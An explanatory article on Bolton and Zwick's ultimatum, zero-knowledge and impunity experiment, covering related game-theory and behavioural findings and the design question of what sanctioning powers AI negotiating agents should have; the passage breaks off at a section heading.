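# Punishment and anonymity in the Bolton and Zwick ultimatum experiment, and whether AI negotiators should be able to sanction counterparts

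## What are the games, and what counts as sanctioning a counterpart?

In the ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. The responder accepts or rejects the division, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with the game in 1982, and researchers have since published thousands more. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that the game attracts researchers because responders who reject a positive offer "burn money", which standard economic theory predicts no one will do.

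In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up the $2 and makes the proposer lose $8. AI agents that negotiate for people or firms can face the same choice, and whoever builds such an agent decides what it can do to a counterpart that treats it badly.

### Three games with $10

Suppose the proposer has $10 to divide and offers the responder $2. In the ultimatum game, the responder can accept the offer, which leaves the proposer with $8, or reject it, which leaves both players with nothing.

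In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other player has no say, so the $2 offer is the outcome. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the name a bit of a misnomer because only one person makes a decision.

The impunity game restores the responder's choice, but refusing no longer harms the proposer. A responder who refuses the $2 loses it, and the proposer still keeps the $8.

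| Game | Responder accepts $2 | Responder refuses $2 | What refusal costs the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | $8 and $2 | $0 and $0 | $8 |
| Dictator | $8 and $2 | Cannot refuse | – |
| Impunity | $8 and $2 | $8 and $0 | Nothing |

*(Proposer's money first.)*

Experimenters have run the impunity game under slightly different rules. In the version that Bolton and colleagues describe, the proposer picks between an equal split and one unequal split, say $5–$5 or $8–$2. The proposer loses money only if the responder refuses the equal split, which hardly anyone does. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, let the proposer offer any amount and had the responder name a minimum acceptable offer. They also hid refusals from the proposer, so the responder could not punish even symbolically.

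### Nash equilibrium and perfect equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to choose, including situations that never come up. The responder's strategy in the $10 game is therefore a list of replies, one for each possible offer. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives this definition, which is standard.

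Suppose the proposer plans to offer $5, and the responder plans to accept $5 or more and reject anything less. Each player gets $5, and neither can do better by changing only their own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. If the proposer offered $4, the responder would reject it and the proposer would earn nothing, while an offer of $6 would leave the proposer only $4. If the responder accepted lower offers too, nothing would change, because the proposer is offering $5 anyway. If the responder held out for more than $5, they would get nothing.

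The same argument holds for any responder minimum from $0 to $10, not just $5, as long as the proposer offers exactly that minimum. Every division of the money is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome, as Güth and Kocher point out, so Nash equilibrium is close to useless for predicting how this game will turn out.

Perfect equilibrium (in full, subgame-perfect equilibrium) is stricter, because it requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium both in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning whatever remains to be played from some point onwards. In the subgame that begins once the proposer has offered $2, the only decision left is the responder's choice between $2 and nothing. The plan above requires the responder to choose nothing. A player who wants money would take the $2, so the pair of plans is not a perfect equilibrium.

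The Nash test does not detect the problem because the $2 offer is never made when both players follow their plans, and the test does not check behaviour off the path of play. The economist Reinhard Selten recalled in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that he introduced the stricter concept to rule out such behaviour in unreached parts of a game.

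To find the perfect equilibrium, reason backwards from the end. The responder accepts any positive amount. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest one, $1 if the players deal in whole dollars, and keeps $9. (An offer of zero also works if the responder, who gets nothing either way, happens to accept it.)

In the impunity game, the responder cannot hurt the proposer by rejecting an offer. A proposer who cuts the offer from $5 to $2 keeps $8 whatever the responder does, so "offer half, and reject anything less" is not even a Nash equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, rejection would hurt the proposer, and the only doubt is whether a self-interested responder would reject. Yet Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara note that the prediction for self-interested players is the same in both games. The proposer makes the smallest possible offer and the responder accepts it. If people play the two games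 differently, the obvious explanation is therefore the responder's power to hurt the proposer.

All of this assumes that the players care only about money. A responder who would rather give up $2 than let an unfair proposer keep $8 has good reason to reject the offer, so that responder's threat to reject is believable. Güth and Kocher interpret rejections as refuting the idea that people maximise their own payoff in every situation, but not the idea that people are rational in a broader sense.

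This matters in practice for software because a builder can program in a fixed minimum. If a program always rejects offers under $5, a proposer who knows this does best to offer $5. But if the proposer is also a program, and it never offers more than $4, the two will never make a deal.

### How people play the ultimatum game

People deviate from the perfect equilibrium. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers offer around 40–50% of the money on average, and the most common offer is an equal split. Responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%.

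In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) assembled figures from several meta-analyses. Scaled to $10, the average offer was $4.15 and the average minimum responders would accept was $2.71. Responders rejected 16% of offers. Fewer than 4% of offers were $1 or less, where the perfect equilibrium lies.

Schank and Miller call the gap between $4.15 and $2.71 puzzling, since a proposer should be able to exploit it by offering less. Part of the answer may be that responders' minimums vary around the average. When Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara asked online participants for their minimum, with 10 cents at stake, 49% demanded an equal split. A proposer who cannot tell what a particular responder will accept therefore runs a real risk of rejection by offering $3. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often people actually reject offers, proposers earn the most by offering 40% or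 half.

Rejection rates for low offers vary widely between experiments. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) gave proposers a choice between an equal split and an 80–20 split, and responders in the ultimatum game rejected the 80–20 split 33.3% of the time. That is far below the near-certain rejection that Güth and Kocher report for slightly lower offers. It is safe to say that responders frequently reject offers under 20%, but a precise rate would not carry over from one setting to another.

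A proposer may make a generous offer to be fair or to avoid rejection, and the ultimatum game alone cannot separate these motives. The impunity game helps to separate them because a refusal does not reduce the proposer's payoff. In Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's experiment, the average offer was 4.82 cents out of 10 in the ultimatum game and 3.81 in the impunity game, which was still far more than the minimum. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found a much larger drop in 1995, when they compared the effects of fear of punishment and fear of the experimenter's disapproval.

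### Kinds of sanction

An ultimatum responder can punish the proposer only by rejecting the offer, but negotiators outside the laboratory have several ways to punish a counterpart. "Sanction" here means any act that lowers a counterpart's payoff in response to something the counterpart did.

The responder has a veto, the power to refuse a deal so that the other side also loses what the deal would have given it. A purchasing agent uses this power when it turns down a supplier's quote for 5,000 valves. Often this takes no willingness to punish. If the firm can buy the valves more cheaply elsewhere, it loses nothing by refusing, and any competent agent should refuse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents in supply-chain bargaining, treats avoiding contracts that leave a party worse off than no deal as a basic test of reliability. Refusal is costly when the quote is unfair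 but still better than the alternative. The gains from the deal are then lost, which lowers two of the study's measures, the rate at which deals close and the share of the possible gains from trade that the parties realise.

How much a veto hurts the other side depends on what that side had to lose. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara compare labour negotiations to the impunity game, because the employer often stays in control whatever employees reject. They compare collective bargaining to the ultimatum game. A shopping agent that refuses a popular retailer's price is like an employee negotiating alone, because the retailer sells to the next customer.

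Costly punishment means giving up something to reduce another player's payoff, and it can reach money the other player already holds. If the $10 game let the responder spend $1 to take $3 away from the proposer, an angry responder who had accepted $2 could end with $1 and leave the proposer with $5. Similarly, an AI agent that books time on a shared laboratory microscope might spend one of its own priority credits to remove three from a group whose agent keeps cancelling at the last minute. The right to refuse an offer includes a veto, but the power to punish in this way exists only if someone builds it.

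An agent can also threaten to do either. A selling agent that tells a buyer it will withdraw a car unless the bid reaches $9,000 is threatening a veto, and if the buyer gives in, the sanction never happens and so harms neither side. Being ready to walk away is not in itself a threat. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) contains a workable rule for sorting agents' private notes, under which a breakdown in talks counts as a threat only when the agent plans to use it as leverage against its opponent. An agent that plans to raise a claim to worsen the position of an opponent who will not back down is making a threat, but one that only predicts failure, prepares for the fallback or raises its own bid is not. By the same rule, a car-selling agent with a private floor of $9,000 makes a threat only when it uses the prospect of withdrawal to move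 the buyer.

Sellers can sanction each other without negotiating, by cutting prices. Suppose a hotel's pricing agent detects that the hotel across the street has dropped its rate from $150 a night to $130, and responds by charging $110 for two weeks. Both hotels may lose revenue while guests pay less. This is hard to tell from ordinary competition, since the price looks the same whether the cut is meant to attract customers or to punish the rival for its discount. The difference matters to guests because, in the theory of tacit collusion, the threat of such punishment can keep both hotels at $150.

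Finally, an agent can call on a third party. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a test in which AI agents negotiate refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales for a simulated user. The agent's moves include rejecting an offer, ending the talks and escalating. In one type of scenario, a company's refund desk falsely claims that its offer is final and cannot be appealed. The desk ignores the agent's evidence until the agent escalates, which also raises the most the desk will pay.

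A sanction is institutional when a rule or an outside body imposes the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents could be penalized with a lower score, which reduces their chance of being selected for high-value transactions, or with restricted access to the network where they deal with each other. The negotiator may start the process with a complaint, but it does not set the penalty and can be penalized itself.

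Retaliation is a sanction given in return for a harm or for an earlier sanction, and it can take any of these forms. For example, the group that lost three microscope credits may spend one of its own to make the scheduler lose three.

### The design question

AI agents that bargain can generally veto a deal by rejecting it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) model negotiation between AI agents with five types of message: offer, counter-offer, accept, reject and disclose. They also note that Agent2Agent, a communication standard adopted by more than 150 organisations, governs how messages travel between agents but doesn't guarantee that the resulting bargains are efficient or resistant to manipulation. The builder or platform would have to add any sanction beyond refusal.

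Simple programs already do badly when they are too yielding or too firm. In Liu's test, a program that took the first offer accepted terms worse than its user's limit in 99% of scenarios, and one that never conceded drove the counterpart away in 97%.

An AI negotiator that cannot sanction a counterpart may be exploited, because the counterpart has little reason to treat the agent's user well. But if the agent can sanction, it may also use that power to keep prices high along with its rivals, or to trade retaliation with a counterpart until both users are worse off. Designers therefore have to decide which sanctioning powers an AI negotiator should have and who should control their use.

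## What did Bolton and Zwick test, and what did they find?

A proposer who offers half the money in an ultimatum game may worry about what the experimenter will think or what the responder will do. Bolton and Zwick (1995), in *Anonymity versus punishment in ultimatum bargaining*, tested these two explanations. One group played the usual game, a second played with each person's choices hidden from the experimenter, and a third played without the responder's power to punish an unequal offer. Hiding the choices changed play somewhat, but far less than removing the power to punish did.

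### The anonymity hypothesis

Bargaining experiments normally keep players from learning who their partners are, but the experimenter still knows who chose what. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (a 1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues argued that subjects may care what the experimenter knows. They may fear that a greedy choice will keep them out of later experiments, or they may dislike looking greedy. Bolton and colleagues point out that the first motive is compatible with pure self-interest, because a subject who gives away $3 today may earn it back at a later session.

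Hoffman and her co-authors tested the idea with the dictator game, in which fear of rejection cannot explain why people give money away. They then ran a "double-blind" version in which only the dictator could know the amount given.

The experimenters put 15 people in room A and 14 in room B and paid each of them $5 for turning up. One person in room A earned another $10 for acting as monitor. The other 14, the dictators, went to the back of the room one at a time, each with a plain envelope, and opened it inside a large cardboard box that hid their hands. Twelve of the envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator kept ten of these 20 items and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so someone who wanted to give $2 left two bills and eight slips. Every envelope therefore came back equally thick. The monitor carried them all to room B, where each person received the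 contents of one.

The last two envelopes held 20 slips of paper and no money, so a person in room B who found only paper could not be sure that a dictator had kept everything.

Of the 36 dictators who played under these rules, two-thirds gave nothing and 84% gave nothing or $1. Two gave half, and one gave $9. Bolton and colleagues report that in an earlier $10 dictator game, which Robert Forsythe and three co-authors ran without hiding choices from the experimenter, 79% gave something and 20% gave half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give in these games mainly because they care what others may think, and only to a small degree because they have a private taste for fairness.

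Using envelopes changed more than anonymity, though. Dictators handled real cash, a fellow subject acted as monitor, and some envelopes held only paper, with no money. Hoffman and her co-authors tried a variant without the monitor and the all-paper envelopes, and Bolton and colleagues report that giving did not differ significantly, which rules out those two features as the cause.

Another of their treatments fits the hypothesis less well. They told some dictators that they had earned the role by scoring well on a current-events quiz, and presented the game as a sale in which the seller names a price. None of these dictators gave $5 and only 4% gave $4, even though the experimenter could see every choice. These results did not differ significantly from the double-blind results at the 5% level (p = 0.09). So people can become much less generous if they feel entitled to the money, even without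 anonymity from the experimenter.

A dictator experiment cannot settle why people make generous offers in the ultimatum game, because there the proposer also has to worry about rejection. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a proposer with M dollars to divide picks the offer X that maximizes u(M − X) × F(X). Here u is the value the proposer places on the money left over, and F(X) is the proposer's own estimate of the chance that the responder will accept. Raising the offer leaves the proposer less money but makes getting it more likely, so a proposer who cares about neither fairness nor the experimenter's opinion could still offer a lot.

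### The punishment hypothesis and the three cells

According to the punishment hypothesis, ultimatum play depends mainly on some responders' willingness to give up money to punish proposers who treat them unfairly, whether or not anyone is watching. To separate this from the anonymity hypothesis, Bolton and Zwick had to change the experimenter's knowledge and the responder's power one at a time. Bolton and colleagues later summarised how they did this.

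They simplified the ultimatum game so that the proposer had only two options for dividing $4. One was an equal split, $2 each. The other favoured the proposer, and it became more lopsided from one round to the next:

- $2.20 for the proposer and $1.80 for the responder
- $2.60 and $1.40
- $3.00 and $1.00
- $3.40 and $0.60
- $3.80 and $0.20

After the fifth round the sequence repeated, for ten rounds in all. The written instructions introduced the game without words such as "offer" or "reject". They described a Player A and a Player B who had to select one of four boxes, each listing a payment to both players. Four boxes covered every outcome because the proposer had two options and the responder had two replies to each.

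Each cell (a group of subjects playing under the same conditions) had ten proposers and ten responders. Over ten rounds, each proposer played each responder exactly once, so rejecting an offer could not get a responder better treatment from the same proposer later. Subjects kept their earnings from all ten games and received no fee for showing up. If no offers were rejected, a proposer would leave with $30 by always choosing the unequal split or $20 by always splitting equally.

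In the cardinal ultimatum cell, the experimenter could see every choice. This was the ordinary ultimatum game apart from the restricted offers.

The zero-knowledge cell used the same game and payoffs, but the experimenter could not tell which subject had made which choice, hence the name. This cell added anonymity to the ordinary game, so any difference between the two cells shows the effect of giving subjects more privacy.

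Bolton and colleagues call the procedure for hiding the choices "quite involved". In a dictator game, one envelope is enough because the dictator decides alone and then leaves. In an ultimatum game, the responder has to see the proposer's choice and reply to it, and the reply has to determine what the proposer earns. Players in this experiment had to do this ten times, with a new partner each time, without the experimenter learning who made which choices.

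In the impunity cell, the experimenter could again see everything, but a responder who refused the unequal split lost only their own share. Hoffman and colleagues describe a property right as, among other things, a guarantee against reprisal. By that description, the impunity game gives the proposer a property right to the larger share.

The two hypotheses differ on how often people will follow the perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer takes the unequal split and the responder accepts. If people behave fairly because the experimenter is watching, they should follow it much more often in the zero-knowledge cell, and the impunity cell should look like the ordinary game. If proposers are afraid of punishment, the increase should appear in the impunity cell instead.

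| Cell | Experimenter sees who chose what | Responder can punish an unequal offer | Anonymity hypothesis predicts | Punishment hypothesis predicts | Perfect-equilibrium play, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal ultimatum | Yes | Yes | Low | Low | 30% |
| Zero knowledge | No | Yes | High | Low | 46% |
| Impunity | Yes | No | Low | High | 100% |

### What the figures show

The last five rounds are a sensible basis for comparison because by then everyone had played with each of the five unequal splits once. Each round had ten games, so each cell's percentage is based on 50 games. Pairs followed the perfect equilibrium in 15 games in the ordinary ultimatum cell, 23 in the zero-knowledge cell and all 50 in the impunity cell.

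Hiding choices from the experimenter closed 16 points of the 70-percentage-point gap between ordinary play and the perfect equilibrium, or a little under a quarter. Removing punishment closed the whole gap. Bolton and Zwick concluded that the results strongly favoured the punishment hypothesis.

The rise from 30% to 46% deserves some caution because it amounts to eight games, and each cell had only ten proposers. Two proposers who chose differently in all five rounds could account for it. It might also come partly from the responders, since a game counts only if the responder accepts. Fong and Bolton (1997), in *Analyzing ultimatum bargaining*, compared the two cells with Bayesian methods and concluded that observation by the experimenter has a small influence, too small to explain most of the departure from perfect-equilibrium play.

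Later evidence suggests that anonymity matters even less. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, noted that earlier studies had mixed results and used methods that differed in many ways at once. They made exactly the same change in anonymity in three of the games most often used to study social preferences, holding everything else constant, and found no significant effect in any of them.

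In the last five rounds of the impunity game, no proposer gave up 20 cents to replace a $2.20/$1.80 split with an equal one. Responders accepted every unequal offer in those rounds, including offers of 20 cents out of $4. If responders in the ordinary game reject such offers because they find accepting them degrading, some responders in the impunity game should have refused too. Their behaviour fits better with the idea that people reject offers to hurt the proposer. However, *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, which replicated the impunity game, raised doubts about why proposers in that game avoid the equal split.

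These percentages cannot be compared with figures from ordinary ultimatum games, in which proposers rarely offer 10% or less. Bolton and Zwick's proposers had no intermediate options, and in the mildest rounds the perfect equilibrium gave the responder 45% of the money. Proposers in those rounds could follow the equilibrium and be only slightly unfair, so the 30% figure does not mean that 30% of people make tiny offers.

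### When an unequal offer stops paying

The ultimatum cell makes it possible to work out exactly how much punishment is needed to make a selfish proposer behave fairly.

Suppose the unequal split would give the proposer x dollars, and the responder will reject it with probability p. Offering it earns x with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so on average it earns (1 − p)x. The equal split earns $2, assuming that the responder always accepts it. The two options are equally good when (1 − p)x = 2, which means

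p = 1 − 2/x.

If the chance of rejection is higher than this, a proposer who wants only to earn as much as possible on average should offer the equal split.

| Unequal split (proposer's share first) | Extra money for the proposer if the responder accepts | Chance of rejection at which the split stops paying | Responders out of ten who must reject to make it a loss | What it costs the responder to take $1 from the proposer |
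|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 and $1.80 | $0.20 | 9% | 1 | $0.82 |
| $2.60 and $1.40 | $0.60 | 23% | 3 | $0.54 |
| $3.00 and $1.00 | $1.00 | 33% | 4 | $0.33 |
| $3.40 and $0.60 | $1.40 | 41% | 5 | $0.18 |
| $3.80 and $0.20 | $1.80 | 47% | 5 | $0.05 |

In the first row, one rejection in ten is enough to make the unequal offer less profitable than the equal split. A proposer who offered $1.80 to ten responders and was rejected once would earn nine times $2.20, or $19.80, while the equal split would have earned $20. Each unequal offer gains the proposer only 20 cents if it is accepted and loses $2 if it is rejected.

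More responders have to reject as the split becomes more lopsided, because the proposer has more to gain. But the threshold never goes above 50%. There are only $4 to divide, so a proposer can get at most double the $2 from an equal split, and a 50% chance of getting nothing cancels out that gain.

The last column shows that greedier offers cost less to punish, although deterring them takes more rejections. A responder who rejects a split of $2.20 and $1.80 gives up $1.80 to cost the proposer $2.20, or 82 cents per dollar of punishment. At $3.80 and $0.20, rejecting costs the responder about 5 cents per dollar.

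A proposer who cannot tell responders apart has to treat them all alike, so a responder who would have accepted 20 cents still gets $2 if enough of the others would have refused the lower offer. Responders who are willing to reject lose money whenever a proposer makes them a low offer, while everyone else benefits at no cost. The same calculation would apply to a pricing program designed only to maximize revenue. Buyers would have to refuse a bad price often enough that it earns less on average than a better one.

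The veto does not have this effect if responders reject too rarely. The formula gives a threshold of 37.5% for an 80–20 split, but responders in the experiment by Buskens and colleagues rejected that split only 33.3% of the time. A proposer who always chose 80–20 would have kept about 53% of the money on average, slightly more than the 50% from splitting equally.

That comparison assumes that the proposer is indifferent to risk, but most people dislike it. A cautious proposer would give up the larger share at a lower chance of rejection. For example, if the value of money to the proposer rises with its square root, so that $4 is worth only twice as much as $1, the threshold for the $3.80 split falls from 47% to 27%.

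Proposers' offers also depend on how likely they believe rejection is, and that belief depends on the setting. In ultimatum games run by Hoffman and colleagues, more than 85% of proposers offered at least $4 out of $10 when they received the role without earning it and the instructions told them to divide a sum of money. When proposers earned the role in the quiz and acted as sellers naming a price, fewer than 45% offered that much. Responders had the same veto in both cases. The proposers who won the quiz may have expected responders to tolerate a lower offer from someone who had earned the position, or they may simply have felt entitled to more, and the offers alone don't show which.

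### Why "play moved to Nash" is the wrong summary

Removing punishment raised perfect-equilibrium play from 30% to nearly 100%. Short accounts of the experiment often describe this as play consistent with the Nash equilibrium, which is a broader category in the ultimatum cell.

If both players care only about money, that cell has two Nash outcomes. In one, the proposer chooses the unequal split and the responder accepts it. In the other, the proposer offers $2 because the responder plans to reject the unequal split with at least the threshold probability shown in the table. A responder's minimum of $5 can support an equal split of $10 in the same way.

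An accepted equal split is a Nash outcome but not a perfect-equilibrium outcome. If all ten proposers in the ultimatum cell had offered $2 in every round and all ten responders had accepted, the rate of perfect-equilibrium play would have been 0%.

Of the 35 games in the ultimatum cell that did not follow the perfect equilibrium, those that ended with an accepted equal split were still consistent with Nash equilibrium. Rejecting an unequal offer was inconsistent with it, because a responder who cared only about money would have done better by accepting. The rate of Nash-consistent play in the cell was therefore 30% plus the share of games that ended with an accepted equal split.

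In the impunity cell, refusing the unequal split does not reduce what the proposer earns, so the equal split is no longer a Nash outcome. The only Nash outcome left is the unequal split followed by acceptance, which is also the perfect equilibrium.

The zero-knowledge cell kept the same payments as the ordinary game, so the threat to reject could support the equal split just as well when the experimenter could not see who was making it. But Bolton and Zwick's third cell removed the equilibrium in which a selfish proposer has a reason to be fair. The proposers there may have been no more selfish, and no better at reasoning about the game, than those who offered $2 in the ultimatum cell.

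## How much of the result was due to removing punishment?

All ten proposers in the impunity cell took the larger share in each of the last five rounds. Responders could not punish them for it, but the design also gave proposers two other reasons to choose it. The equal split was the only choice that a responder could still veto, and a proposer who never chose it still left responders a quarter of the money. When later experimenters changed these features, proposers were much more generous than the 1995 result would suggest, though they still gave less than proposers who faced a veto.

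### The equal split as the risky choice

Bolton and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that a responder would refuse an equal split, but even a small fear of refusal could make that split look more expensive. If a proposer sees a 10% chance that a refusal will lose them the whole $2, the equal split is worth $1.80 on average. In the mildest round, where the alternative is a certain $2.20, splitting equally then costs 40 cents instead of 20. In the most lopsided round, the cost rises only from $1.80 to $2. The flaw therefore matters most in the rounds where a mildly generous person would have been most likely to split equally.

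Puzzled by the 1995 results, Ben Greiner replicated the impunity game and systematically varied it in a 2004 working paper, *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*. Almost no responders refused an equal split, but proposers behaved as if a considerable share would. Greiner concluded that neither selfishness nor a taste for fairness or reciprocity could explain this, even in models that allow for mistakes. He suggested that proposers fail to think even one step ahead and may rely on rules of thumb.

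Greiner (2023), in *Strategic uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, studied the ultimatum, dictator and impunity games, focusing on strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what another player will do. Conte, Güth and Pezanis-Christou found that players more exposed to this uncertainty in alternating-offer bargaining responded less to the game's parameters and had distorted beliefs about other people's behaviour.

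If proposers dislike uncertainty, they should favour the equal split when it is the safe choice. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999), in *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*, tested such a game with 192 people in Bonn and Jerusalem. Proposers chose between an equal split of ten points, which the responder could not refuse, and an 8–2 split, which the responder could veto. In half of the sessions proposers saw each reply immediately, while in the other half they saw only a question mark and learned their total earnings at the end.

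In the first round, 70.8% of the proposers who would get no feedback chose the equal split, compared with 50% of those who would get feedback. Abbink and colleagues think that proposers with feedback were testing how much responders would tolerate. Proposers without feedback could learn nothing from a test, so more of them took the certain five points. In Bolton and Zwick's impunity cell, proposers who chose the larger share were certain to get it.

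Uncertainty about the equal split cannot explain the whole difference between the 1995 cells, because responders in the ordinary ultimatum cell could refuse an equal split too. Under the impunity rules, the unequal split went from risky to certain. That certainty may have attracted some proposers who would have given up a little money for fairness if both options had been equally safe.

In Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's impunity game, proposers risked nothing by making a low offer, because they kept the rest of the money whatever the responder decided. Sixty-one per cent offered half, compared with 84% in the ultimatum game. Proposers had only 10 cents to divide, so generosity cost them little. Still, most offered half when neither punishment nor uncertainty gave them a reason to.

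### Giving when nobody can punish

Dictators often give money away even though the recipient cannot respond, yet the impunity proposers, surprisingly, kept as much as they could. Bolton, Katok and Zwick ran their 1998 experiment to explain this discrepancy. Their dictators, students at Penn State University, had $10 to divide, either in a single game or in ten $1 games with ten different recipients. Some could choose from six divisions, ranging from keeping everything to an equal split, while others could choose only between those two extremes.

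In the single $10 game, 56% of the dictators with six options left nothing, compared with 93% of those with two options. A dictator in the second group who wanted to leave $2 had to leave either $5 or nothing, and nearly everyone in that position seems to have left nothing. Bolton and colleagues named this the "I'm-no-saint" effect, in which people who must give either more or less than they want to will give less.

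Bolton and Zwick's proposers also had only two options, but the ten-game sessions suggest that this does not explain their selfishness. A dictator who plays ten $1 games with two options can still leave $2 in total by splitting four of the games equally and keeping everything in the other six. Total giving in these sessions did not differ significantly from total giving in ten games with six options, or from giving in the single game with six options. Of the 25 dictators who played ten games with six options, 13 gave different amounts to different recipients, mostly in a way that looked random.

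Bolton and colleagues concluded that dictators decide how much to keep from the whole session and hand out the remainder haphazardly. In the impunity game, a proposer who took the unequal split in all ten rounds kept $30 of the $40 and left $10, or 25%. Most dictators leave less than that when they can choose the amount. Across four treatments with 110 dictators, the average gift was 13.5% of the money, and at least three-quarters of the dictators left 20% or less. The impunity proposers may have seemed so selfish because even the unequal split made them give more than most people want to.

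Bolton and colleagues found no significant difference between the impunity game and the ten-game, two-option dictator sessions in how many people left more than 25% (p = 0.35). But a test with only ten impunity proposers would easily miss a real difference. If one person in ten would have left clearly more than 25%, a random group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. The 50 games behind the 100% figure came from those same ten people, so they are much weaker evidence about proposers in general than games from 50 separate proposers would be.

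Bolton and colleagues gave one group of dictators a choice between leaving $5 and leaving $4, which resembles the mildest impunity round. Although the more generous choice cost only $1 more, the proportion leaving $5 was not significantly higher than in the six-option game. This makes it less surprising that no impunity proposer gave up 20 cents to split equally in the last five rounds.

Bolton and colleagues also checked whether dictators give because the experimenter is watching. In an anonymous version, dictators put the money they wanted to give in identical unmarked boxes and dropped the boxes into a common bin. They gave slightly more than dictators whose choices the experimenter could see. Bolton and colleagues suspect that earlier studies disagreed because of how their instructions were worded. People may feel more obliged to share money "provisionally allocated" to both players than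 money they divide in a "game".

Dictator giving therefore undermines the idea that people stop being generous once nobody can punish them, but it does not explain the difference between the 1995 cells. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum cell faced the same splits over the same ten rounds, and always choosing the unequal split would have offered their responders 25% too. Yet only 30% of their later games ended with an accepted unequal split.

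### Refusing when it hurts only the responder

No responder in the 1995 impunity cell refused an unequal offer in the last five rounds, but in three other studies that used different methods, about 30–40% of responders who faced an unfair offer refused it under impunity, even though this made the outcome more unequal. The refusal rate was about half the rate in the ultimatum game, and about the same whether or not the proposer learned of the refusal.

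Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's responders also demanded less under impunity. Their average minimum was 3.08 cents out of 10, compared with 3.96 in the ultimatum game, though 32% still demanded half.

Economists often explain refusals with a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the first player's satisfaction is

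U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. The model assumes that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

Suppose Bolton and Zwick's proposer offers the responder s dollars out of $4. Accepting leaves the responder 4 − 2s dollars behind, so acceptance is worth s − α(4 − 2s). Refusing is worth zero in the ultimatum game, so the responder refuses if acceptance is worth less than that, which happens when

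α > s / (4 − 2s).

| Unequal split (proposer's share first) | Responder's disadvantage after accepting | Aversion α above which the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $2.20 and $1.80 | $0.40 | 4.5 |
| $2.60 and $1.40 | $1.20 | 1.17 |
| $3.00 and $1.00 | $2.00 | 0.5 |
| $3.40 and $0.60 | $2.80 | 0.21 |
| $3.80 and $0.20 | $3.60 | 0.06 |

Only a responder who hates being behind would refuse $1.80, whereas a slight aversion is enough to refuse 20 cents.

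Under impunity, a responder who refuses gets nothing while the proposer keeps 4 − s dollars, so refusing is worth −α(4 − s). Accepting is worth s(1 + α) more than refusing, so the responder should accept any offer above zero. A responder who cares more about inequality has more reason to accept. With α = 1 and an offer of 20 cents, accepting is worth −3.40 and refusing is worth −3.80.

The Fehr–Schmidt model therefore fits the responders in the 1995 impunity cell, but it cannot explain the third or more who refuse unfair offers in other impunity games. Other common motives do not explain these refusals either. Kritikos and Tan (2016) point out in *Influence in the Face of Impunity* that responders who are altruistic, spiteful or averse to waste should also accept.

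Insult or anger is a more natural explanation. Buskens and colleagues consider whether people refuse because they prefer the result or because their emotions override their preferences, and they favor preferences. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* argues for emotions. Both could be right, because refusals fall by about half when they no longer hurt the proposer. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision* offers some support for a mixture. Two brain regions, the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, were more active in both games when people received and refused unfair offers. A third, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active during refusals than acceptances only when refusing punished the proposer. This is weak evidence about motives, because each region has many functions.

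Refusals under impunity are evidence that responders don't refuse only to punish. But they don't weaken the claim that fear of a veto makes proposers offer more, because a proposer in the ultimatum game loses the money whether the responder refuses out of revenge or because they feel insulted.

Proposers also react to refusals that cost them nothing. Kritikos and Tan compared a dictator game with two impunity games, each played over €10, using 280 students at a German university. Proposers found out whether the responder had refused in only one of the impunity games.

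| Game | Average offer | Proposers offering nothing | Proposers offering about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 20.4% | 10% | 12% |
| Impunity, proposer sees refusal | 22.2% | 26% | 28% |
| Impunity, proposer does not see refusal | 15.7% | 44% | 10% |

When proposers could see refusals, some offered more than dictators typically do and others offered nothing. Kritikos and Tan suggest that the first group wanted to avoid letting the responder down, while the second did not want to waste a gift that might be refused. Six of the seven responders who received offers of up to 10% did refuse. When refusals were hidden, average offers fell significantly below those in the dictator game. According to Kritikos and Tan, proposers in Bolton and Zwick's impunity game could not see refusals either, which could be another reason why they looked so selfish.

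### Learning as a rival explanation

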